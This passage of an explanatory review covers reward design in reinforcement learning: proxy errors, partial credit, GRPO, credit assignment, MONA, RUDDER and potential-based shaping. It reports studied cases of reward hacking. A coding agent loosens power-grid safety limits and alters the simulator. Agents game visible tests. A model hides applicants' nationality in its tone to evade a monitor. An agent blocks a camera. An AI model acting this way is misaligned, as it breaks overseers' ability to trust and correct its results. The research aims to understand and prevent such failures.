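|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Bad | 0.45 | −1 | −0.45 | −0.045 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit grows eight times as fast as the best output's. The mediocre output soon takes up most of the probability, which pushes the average reward towards 0.8 and shrinks the best output's advantage from 1 to about 0.2. By then the best output's probability has fallen below 0.05, so its logit hardly grows. If the designers wrongly score the mediocre output at −1, only the best output gains. Integrating these growth rates over time shows that the best output reaches a probability of 50% after about 8 units of time with the wrong score, but only after several hundred with the right one.

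Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is unlikely enough at the start. If its starting probability is p, the time needed grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) under the true reward, but no faster than p^(−1) when the mediocre output gets a low score. The theorem assumes that bad outputs start with a fairly small share of the probability. The researchers' simulations, which started from probabilities much like those in the table, also stalled.

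Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance can slow learning, but it isn't what holds the learner back at the start of this example. The initial variance is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the wrong one. Under the true reward, it collapses only later, as nearly all the probability gathers on one output.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues call scoring the mediocre output at −1 a beneficial error, but it also makes the proxy hackable. A policy that always gives the mediocre output has a proxy reward of −1 and a true reward of 0.8. A policy that gives the best output 10% of the time and the bad one otherwise gets −0.8 on both. The proxy therefore ranks the much worse policy higher, yet this learner reaches the best output far sooner when trained on the proxy than on the true reward.

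An error in an output's proxy reward usually does no harm if that reward is below the starting average, because the output's logit will generally fall whatever the exact figure. The exception is when the output is actually the best one. An error about a very unlikely output also has little effect, because the output's growth is multiplied by its probability.

This second kind of protection weakens as training goes on. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the true reward give nearly the same policy for a given length of training if the wrongly scored outputs start out unlikely enough. For outputs with no features in common, each extra unit of training time makes this requirement about 22,000 times stricter. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the error may not matter even when the condition isn't met. But the result doesn't rule out that a hack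 too rare to affect early training will take over later.

Harmful errors include ordinary reward hacking, where a bad output scores higher than the best one. A less obvious error is a moderately good score for a bad output that the learner already tends to produce. The learner then stalls on it as it would on a mediocre output. The best output still has the highest score, so the proxy is not misaligned, and longer training will eventually help.

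These conclusions change if the outputs share features. When the best and mediocre outputs are similar, raising the logit of one also raises the other's, so the mediocre output can help the learner reach the best one. When their features point in opposite directions, the delay is longer and the learner may never reach the best output.

### Partial credit and language models

Partial credit is meant to make a reward more informative, but it often rewards outputs that stall learning. For example, a coding task may give half marks to a program that passes half its tests. If the model is much more likely to produce a half-right program than a right one, it may learn to produce half-right programs and stop improving.

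Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts that each came with two extra requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement the model met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model started out much better at one requirement, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it started out about equally good at each, both rewards tended to work well.

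There were exceptions. With partial credit, the model sometimes learned both requirements quickly even though it started out much better at one. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed, especially when the model almost never met both requirements at the start. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward did better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

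They also examined how developers choose reward models, the neural networks that score a language model's answers. The usual test measures how accurately a reward model ranks answers. The researchers devised a version that doesn't penalise a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the language model's average, since training is unlikely to favour those answers. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model to stand in for the true reward.

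The new measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to mistakes about unlikely answers didn't consistently help, although such mistakes are harmless according to the theory. The choice of prompts for measuring accuracy mattered more. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, predicted improvement much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

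The theory covers only a simple setting. The learner makes one choice in response to one prompt, so it never has to work out which of many actions earned the reward. Its logits are a linear function of its parameters, unlike those of a neural network. It also follows the exact gradient, the direction that increases expected reward fastest, whereas real training estimates this from sampled outputs. Simulations with sampled outputs stalled in the same way, but Shang and colleagues leave multi-step tasks to future work.

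### When safe outcomes are rare

Some reward errors only waste training time, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers how much harm an error could cause if the learner were extremely capable. It studies consequentialist objectives, which are rewards that depend only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it.

The paper sets the threshold for catastrophe between the true rewards expected from two kinds of ignorant policy. A robot with an untrained network falls over and does little good or harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world to get it. An outcome therefore counts as catastrophic when it is clearly worse than what the harmless policy would achieve. How terrible that is depends on the task. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. It loosens the safety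 limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

The main theorem makes several strong assumptions. The designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything relevant about the environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Whether the agent can bring about an outcome is independent of how good that outcome is. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about how good the others are.

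Under these assumptions, a proxy that avoids catastrophe must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the result of optimising an arbitrary reward, and it grows roughly with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. The designers need a list of about 1/p safe outcomes, because the agent may be unable to reach any particular one.

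Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary reward leads to about 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Developers already train language models on far more data. The paper gets a prohibitive amount for its coding agent by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the list contains millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how hard it is to identify any safe outcome, which takes far fewer bits if safe outcomes are common, so the theorem is alarming only if they are extraordinarily rare.

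The independence assumption is also questionable, since people who object to one blackout will object to most others. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes into known clusters within which rewards are identical, and gives a similar bound based on the chance of reaching a cluster. The paper argues that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The theorem still assumes that rewards in different clusters are independent, so it doesn't cover a learner that can apply a general principle across clusters.

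A third theorem concerns a less capable agent, which is penalised for moving away from the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. Some proxy and some strength of penalty will make the agent do better than those policies, however few bits the designers can provide, as long as there is some chance that the policies differ in how well they work. The theorem gives no way to find a suitable strength. Designers can use the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues to decide when to stop, but only if they know roughly how wrong their reward is.

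## Why do long tasks make a poor reward more damaging?

In a long task, a learner must work out which of its many earlier actions earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. The longer the task, the less an uninformative reward helps with this, and the more chances the learner has to earn a misaligned reward by straying from the intended task.

### How a distant reward fades

Long tasks make a poor reward more damaging partly because discounting shrinks distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004%. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight at 1,000 steps to 37%, but the return then includes randomness from many more steps.

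Suppose each step adds an independent random amount to the return, with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the whole return is then 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000. To estimate a policy's average return with a standard error of 0.5, the learner needs 400 episodes of the shorter task and 40,000 of the longer one. It needs roughly that precision to detect whether an early action adds one point to the return.

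The learner also has to come across the reward before it can learn from it. If a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, a learner that guesses will succeed about once in a million attempts.

In temporal-difference learning, a learner updates its estimate for each state from its estimate for the next one, so it does not have to wait for the end of the episode. Information about a reward then passes backwards through a chain of estimates, most of which are wrong at first. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates needed to correct the error grows exponentially with the delay before the reward.

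Delaying rewards harms learning even when the total reward stays the same. In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) took simulated robots that normally earn a reward at every step and instead gave them the accumulated reward every k steps. Performance worsened as k increased. When the whole reward came at the end of the episode, Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, learned no useful behaviour.

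### When every attempt fails

Language models often learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same prompt several times and compares the results. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

and training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. As Razin and colleagues found for rewards in general, no variance means no learning.

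When success earns 1 and failure 0, the chance that a group is wasted in this way is (1 − p)^g + p^g, where p is the success rate and g is the group size. With groups of eight, 92% are wasted at a 1% success rate, and more than half are wasted when the success rate is below about 8%.

Long tasks easily push the success rate that low. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 10-step task in 60% of attempts and a 90-step task in 1%. Fewer than 2% of groups carry no gradient on the first task, compared with 92% on the second. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) examines a training run in which 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point.

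The few groups that do contain a success also give less reliable updates. With groups of eight and a 1% success rate, about 97% of these groups contain exactly one success. The update then depends on a single example, which *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) identifies as a source of noise. That success has an advantage of 2.65, and every step in it gets the same credit, including any mistakes the agent later corrected.

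*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This doesn't establish that these failures cause poor performance, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same mechanism as an advantage because it automatically concentrates training on prompts that the model sometimes gets right. But a developer with only very long tasks may not have such prompts. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies. DAPO discards wasted groups and samples new ones, which at a 1% success rate means generating about 104 attempts for each useful group of eight. RL-ZVP builds a training signal from the model's uncertainty about each word or word fragment. A teacher can also supply some of the missing successes.

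A shortcut may not get harder as the task gets longer. Editing a test file, for example, takes about the same few steps whether the program is large or small. If honest work succeeds in 1% of attempts and a shortcut gets past the grader in 20%, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain an honest success and 83% will contain a rewarded shortcut. The reward can therefore provide much more training signal for the shortcut than for the intended behaviour.

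### A more far-sighted learner

Task length can also change which behaviour earns the highest return. Under Reward B with γ = 0.95, lifting and dropping the block forever earns more than carrying it eight cells to the shelf, but this depends on the discount factor.

| γ | Going straight to the shelf | Lifting forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.68 | 2.78 |
| 0.90 | 5.30 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 7.63 | 10.26 |
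| 0.99 | 10.23 | 50.25 |

At γ = 0.9, delivery is narrowly the best policy, so a designer who tested Reward B at that setting would see nothing wrong. If the designer then raised γ to 0.95, perhaps to help the robot learn a longer task, the best policy would become the endless lifting cycle. Moving the shelf farther away has the same effect. With γ still at 0.9 and the shelf nine cells away, delivery is worth 4.87, less than the 5.26 for lifting forever.

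Lowering the discount factor γ doesn't reliably fix the problem. At γ = 0.8, the delivery is so far off that its discounted reward is too small to outweigh the next lift, so the cycle again has the higher return. Reward B makes delivery the better choice only when γ is between about 0.82 and 0.90. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with the same pattern, in which one of two branches is best for very small and very large discount factors and the other is best in between. Reward A, which is given only for delivery, makes delivery the better choice at every γ above zero, even if the robot learns it slowly.

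### Hints along the way

Designers of long tasks are under constant pressure to add hints like the one in Reward B. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents. They found that a single reward or pass/fail check at the end gives developers less information as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. They also warn that if the training and evaluation signals share assumptions about what counts as progress, both may be wrong in the same way.

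Each added signal gives the learner something new to exploit. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), language models received a reward that depended on the length of their reasoning. With enough training, they learned to exploit it by repeating themselves, and the researchers had to add a penalty for repetition. That penalty worked best with a low discount factor, which kept it close to the repeated words, while the reward for a correct answer needed a high one. When the researchers lowered the discount factor for correctness, the model quickly abandoned any approach that didn't soon lead to the answer.

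Coding agents get much of their feedback from tests of individual features. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests as they worked. For a database, these might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while hidden tests checked that the two worked together, as the written specification required. The researchers call the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap.

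Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests. On tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points. On tasks with over 25,000 lines, it reached 100, because a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its compiler.

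However, many of the gaps probably come from ordinary bugs. An agent that tries but fails to make two features work together gets the same score as one that games the tests, and weaker models had larger gaps. Code size also explained only about a fifth of the variation. The short tasks had an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, and the long ones 54 for 45,600, so the proxy checked a much smaller share of each long program. Real projects also outgrow their tests, but it means the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

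### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop the learner from planning for later rewards at all. It targets multi-step reward hacking, where the learner earns an undeserved return only by combining at least two steps. Under Reward B, dropping the block is one such step, because it earns nothing until the robot lifts the block again.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of maximising the return, a MONA learner picks the action a in state s that maximises

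r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The learner can still carry out long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, for instance because they all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on proper tests that the researchers held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. Both versions had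 the same rewards for each step, and differed only in whether the reward for the code could influence how the model wrote the tests.

The second experiment involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never penalised these descriptions. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally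 reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, and the ordinary model still hid the nationality, so pressure from the monitor can't fully explain why it did so.

A third experiment, Camera Dropbox, varied the optimisation horizon. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Blocking the camera earns more reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a short horizon pushed in one box, as intended, while agents with a longer horizon blocked the camera. When the overseer's judgements were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but there was still a horizon at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

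*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the original data for agents with neural networks. Agents hacked 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and 0.0% with MONA, and the MONA agents did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Those agents had a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples, the best resulting agent never hacked but did the task only 11.9% of the time. Its training was hundreds of times shorter than the original, and an agent that can barely push a box has little opportunity to block a camera, so the absence of hacking is little evidence of whether learned overseers prevent it.

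### What short-sightedness costs

A MONA learner won't discover a good plan that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, partly with a move that looked like a blunder to experts. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still detect and fix.

The method doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. A shorter horizon also doesn't always make an agent safer or less capable. In a small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

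The overseer must not know the outcome when giving approval. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading the summary. The trained model learned to influence that decision through its tone, and the hack returned. Many automatic methods of scoring intermediate steps also use outcomes this way.

### Spreading the return over earlier steps

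Another way to help with credit assignment is to give the same total reward earlier. In RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, a neural network with a memory predicts the episode's final return after every step, and the change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step. If the predictions after four steps are 2, 5, 4 and 10, the rewards are 2, 3, −1 and 6. These add up to the final return of 10, and the agent learns at once that the third step was a mistake. A correction at the end makes up for any error in the last prediction.

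Every episode keeps its original total reward, so the best policies stay the same even when the predictions are poor. The proof assumes no discounting, because giving a discounted reward earlier would change its value.

One of the tasks used to test RUDDER has a bomb some distance from the agent. Going to defuse it brings a small penalty at each step and, half the time, 1,000 points, but only at the end of the episode. Running away brings small rewards immediately. RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb faster than all the standard methods in the comparison, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the length of the delay.

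RUDDER's results on 52 Atari games were more modest. It learned faster than the baseline on 32 and finished with a higher score on 29. The gains were largest on four games the researchers had chosen for their delayed rewards. The predictor takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and may produce spurious rewards, so RUDDER offers little benefit when rewards already come promptly.

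Gangwani and colleagues reward each action in a state with the average return of all past episodes that included it, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so they don't need a predictor. Useless actions in a successful episode get credit too, but they also appear in failed episodes, which lowers their average. On the simulated robots whose whole reward came at the end, agents learned faster with this rule than with more elaborate methods. The rule has no proof of convergence, and because it averages over episodes, it lacks RUDDER's guarantee about the best policies. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a compromise between the two approaches that fits the return using a random selection of steps from each episode.

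### Credit for language-model agents

Language-model agents often receive written feedback after each action, and Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use it to adjust the credit. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, a reply such as "Nothing happens" counts as −1 and "You pick up" as +1. A further penalty applies when several recent actions in a row have failed or made no visible progress. The combined score C then changes the return R for that step to

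w × R, with w = 1 + λC

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment and fixed limits keep w from becoming extreme. The researchers tested the method, EFCA, on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

| Model | Training method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% |
| | GraphGPO | 92.7% | 78.7% |
| | EFCA | 95.3% | 75.9% |
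| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| | GraphGPO | 95.3% | 80.3% |
| | EFCA | 96.0% | 78.9% |

Most of EFCA's improvement over GRPO isn't due to the feedback. EFCA builds on methods that already compare individual steps, and one of these, GiGPO, reached 90.9% on ALFWorld with the smaller model. GraphGPO, a rival method of the same kind, had a higher success rate on WebShop.

Multiplying the return usefully leaves a failed episode with a return of zero at zero, however many objects the agent picks up, but it also means the method can't help when every attempt in a group fails. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles that case by adding a reward instead. Before each action, the agent states what it believes about its surroundings, such as whether a key is in a box, and it earns a reward when the next observation agrees. Failed attempts can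 then still earn different rewards, depending on how accurate the agent's beliefs were. With the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the method reached 93.2% on ALFWorld, 20.4 points above GRPO in the same experiments. In principle, an agent could also collect this reward by staying where nothing changes and its beliefs are easy to confirm.

### Could any of these methods repair Reward B?

Redistributing a reward can't correct it if it favours the wrong behaviour. Suppose episodes of the block task last at most 100 steps, without discounting. Going straight to the shelf earns 11 under Reward B, and lifting and dropping the block until time runs out earns 50. RUDDER would divide up these totals without changing them, so it would only help the robot find the lift-and-drop cycle sooner. The averaging method of Gangwani and colleagues would do the same. Once the robot had tried both behaviours, dropping the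 block would get credit from episodes worth 50, while carrying it to the shelf would get credit from episodes worth 11. EFCA would also scale up a return that already favours the wrong behaviour.

MONA could repair it, given a suitable overseer. Suppose the overseer gives 0.1 for each step towards the shelf and nothing for dropping the block. A MONA robot holding the block would get 0.1 for carrying it and 0 for dropping it, so it carries the block to the shelf. This weak signal is enough because MONA's horizon is short. If an ordinary learner received the same approval as an extra reward at γ = 0.95, going straight to the shelf would be worth 8.27, still well below the 10.26 for lifting forever.

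The repair depends on the overseer knowing that delivery is the aim. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the best future return under the original reward, a MONA learner finds a policy that is optimal for that reward. If approval were calculated this way from Reward B, dropping the block would score higher than carrying it, and the robot would go back to lifting it forever.

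## Can extra rewards speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best?

Reward B came from adding a sensible-looking hint to Reward A, and the hint changed which behaviour was best. Designers can prevent this by using potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. They proved that under standard conditions, any policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, as Wiewiora (2003) explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

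### Charging for lost ground

The designer starts by writing a potential function, Φ, which scores how promising each state is. Whenever the learner moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ignoring the discount, the learner gains reward equal to the rise in potential when it makes progress and loses reward equal to the fall when it retreats. A simple progress bonus has no penalty for retreating, so a learner can collect it repeatedly by moving in a loop. Ng and colleagues discussed a simulated cyclist that received a bonus for riding towards its goal and could get more reward by riding in circles.

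The robot with the block could do the same. Suppose the designers add 2 points to Reward A for every step that brings the block closer to the shelf. One step from the shelf, the robot can deliver the block for 12 points. If it steps back and forth instead, it earns 2γ + 2γ³ + 2γ⁵ + … = 19.49 points, so it does better by never delivering. A bonus of 1 point would have been safe, because delivery would earn 11 points and the loop only 9.74, but the designers would need to repeat this calculation for every new task.

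Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested such a bonus on an agent that had to cross a small grid. The bonus rewarded every move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal. The agent didn't learn the task in any of the 20 runs, and after training it moved in loops in almost every episode. When the researchers used the same distance as a potential, the agent learned the task in most runs.

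Giving a bonus only once prevents loops. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which route the learner prefers.

### Why the order of policies stays the same

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

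The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens for every state in the middle of the episode. Only the two ends survive:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, this leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policies stay in the same order. If the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the original and shaped rewards are equivalent, so a learner can't hack one by optimising the other.

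The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.95, the last step into the good state scores 100 + 9.5 = 109.5 and the last step into the worthless one scores 950, so the learner prefers the worthless state. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the scores to 100 and 0. These scores leave out the previous state's potential, which is subtracted equally in both cases. Grześ applies the same rule to any state in which a time limit cuts the episode short.

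The potential also has to depend on the state alone. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) tested potentials that also depended on the action, using a pole-balancing task with a top score of 500. A potential that favoured good actions led to a score of about 9, and one that favoured bad actions led to 500. If good actions have a potential of c, an agent that keeps choosing them receives an extra reward of γc − c at every step, which is slightly negative. The theorem doesn't cover potentials that depend on the action, so these results don't contradict it.

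The potential can change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which cites a 2012 proof. But the added reward must still take the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the other half of the 1999 theorem, which is that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards, no other reward added to individual steps is sure to keep the best policies, apart from a rescaling of the original reward.

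### Shaping the block task

For the block task, a natural potential is minus the number of cells between the block and the shelf, whether or not the robot is holding the block. It starts at −8 and reaches 0 on delivery. With γ = 0.95, carrying the block from eight cells away to seven earns 0.95 × (−7) + 8 = 1.35. Carrying it from eight cells away to nine earns −0.55, and dropping it at eight earns 0.40.

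Reward A helps an untrained robot learn because even its first step in the right direction scores higher than the alternatives.

Dropping the block earns an extra reward of 0.40 because the distance hasn't changed and discounting shrinks a negative potential. Lifting it again earns another 0.40, and so on for as long as the robot continues. After discounting, these rewards add up to 0.40 / (1 − 0.95) = 8. Lifting the block and carrying it straight to the shelf earns larger extra rewards that stop at delivery, and their discounted total is also 8.

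| Reward | Behaviour | Original return | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Going straight to the shelf | 6.63 | 14.63 |
| A | Lifting forever | 0 | 8.00 |
| B | Going straight to the shelf | 7.63 | 15.63 |
| B | Lifting forever | 10.26 | 18.26 |

Under Reward B, lifting forever is ahead by 2.62 (before rounding) both with and without shaping. A better potential wouldn't help, because the proof holds for every Φ. Larger extra rewards wouldn't help either, because multiplying the potential by 100 shifts both returns by the same 800.

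The guarantee that makes shaping safe for Reward A also prevents it from repairing Reward B. Shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even when that policy is not what the designers want. The same must be true of any other guidance guaranteed to leave the optimum unchanged. The penalty of 0.3 for dropping the block could repair Reward B only because it lacked this guarantee.

Shaping might make Reward B look better for a while. Early in training, the robot responds mostly to immediate rewards, which are higher for carrying the block than for dropping it, so it might deliver the block a few times before it learns the value of repeated lifting. A potential based on Reward B would remove this delay. If Φ is the best return available from each state under Reward B, dropping the block from eight cells away scores 0 and carrying it a cell closer scores −0.49.

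### A different starting point

Wiewiora showed what shaping does to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to this error. Now take a second learner that gets no shaping but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for each state s. Its error contains γΦ(s′) from the next state's estimates and −Φ(s) from the current one's, which is the same addition. Given the same experience, both learners correct their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose actions in the same way, because adding a constant to every action in a state doesn't change which action looks best or by how much.

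For a robot with a table of estimates, shaping is therefore the same as starting with the guess that a state d cells from the shelf is worth −d. Shaping can help at first without affecting the final result because experience gradually overwrites the guess. The exact equivalence doesn't hold for every learning rule or for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

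The learner's starting estimates of future reward can greatly affect how quickly it learns. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the learner has to reach a goal. If the estimates start too low, the time to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The growth is only polynomial if they start too high and the environment involves no chance, because the learner tries another action whenever one turns out worse than estimated.

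Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that even an ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the learner's initial estimates. They used the exact best return from each state as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The right action then scores 0 and every other action scores less. A learner whose estimates started at 0 soon found the route, but learners that started at 1 or −1 hadn't found it after 100,000 steps. When estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the learner has to try them all, possibly many times. A wrong action can turn out better than estimated when estimates start at −1, and the learner keeps repeating it.

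One way to improve potential-based reward shaping is to add a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end of the episode. This changes the reward for each step by a fixed amount and doesn't change the best policy, but it can determine whether training succeeds. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, only two of the shifts tested led to reliable success. In the pole-balancing task, shifting the potential in one direction led to better performance than training without shaping, while shifting it in the other left performance close to zero.

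### What policy gradients leave of it

Many learners adjust their action probabilities directly instead of choosing actions from a table of estimates. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the learner makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. Gupta and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping does not change this method's average update.

The proof uses the telescoping sum again. The extra rewards from any step t onwards add up to −Φ(sₜ), whichever action the learner takes in that state. Shaping therefore pushes all the actions in a state up or down by the same amount. Because the actions' probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel on average.

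The individual updates do change, because the −Φ(sₜ) term subtracts a number, called a baseline, from the return before each update. A good baseline reduces the random variation between updates, and a bad one increases it. Suppose a learner chooses between two equally likely actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and a single parameter raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. Each update is half the reward if the learner takes the first action, and minus half the reward if it takes the second.

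| Potential of the state | Update after the first action | Update after the second action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |

A potential of 0.5 removes all the noise, while a potential of 3 multiplies the variance by 25. Gupta and colleagues point out that the best possible return, often recommended as the ideal potential, can likewise be too high while the policy is still poor.

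Shaping would have no effect on a method that scores whole attempts, such as GRPO. It would add the same −Φ(s₀) to every attempt in a group and to the group mean, so every advantage would be unchanged and the model would still learn nothing from a group of failures. *PGPO* (2026), a method for language-model agents, avoids this by turning the differences in potential between steps directly into advantages, but the telescoping proof doesn't automatically apply to that use.

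Shaping can still help a policy-gradient learner, because the proof that it leaves the average update unchanged assumes that the learner uses full returns. Most modern algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates the return from each state, and evaluate an action partly by the critic's estimate for the next state. An untrained critic's estimates don't yet reflect that a step towards the shelf is worth more than a step away, but the shaping rewards of 1.35 and −0.55 for those steps supply this information immediately. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the benefit disappears once the critic's estimates have fully adjusted to the potential, because the shaping then cancels out of every update.

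### When does shaping speed up learning?

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's main experiment compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest safe path. The agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a wall or in a line of lava that ended the episode on contact. It could see only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells around itself. The agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm with a critic. The researchers fixed their main comparisons and statistical tests in advance. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, for ten runs in each case.

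| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
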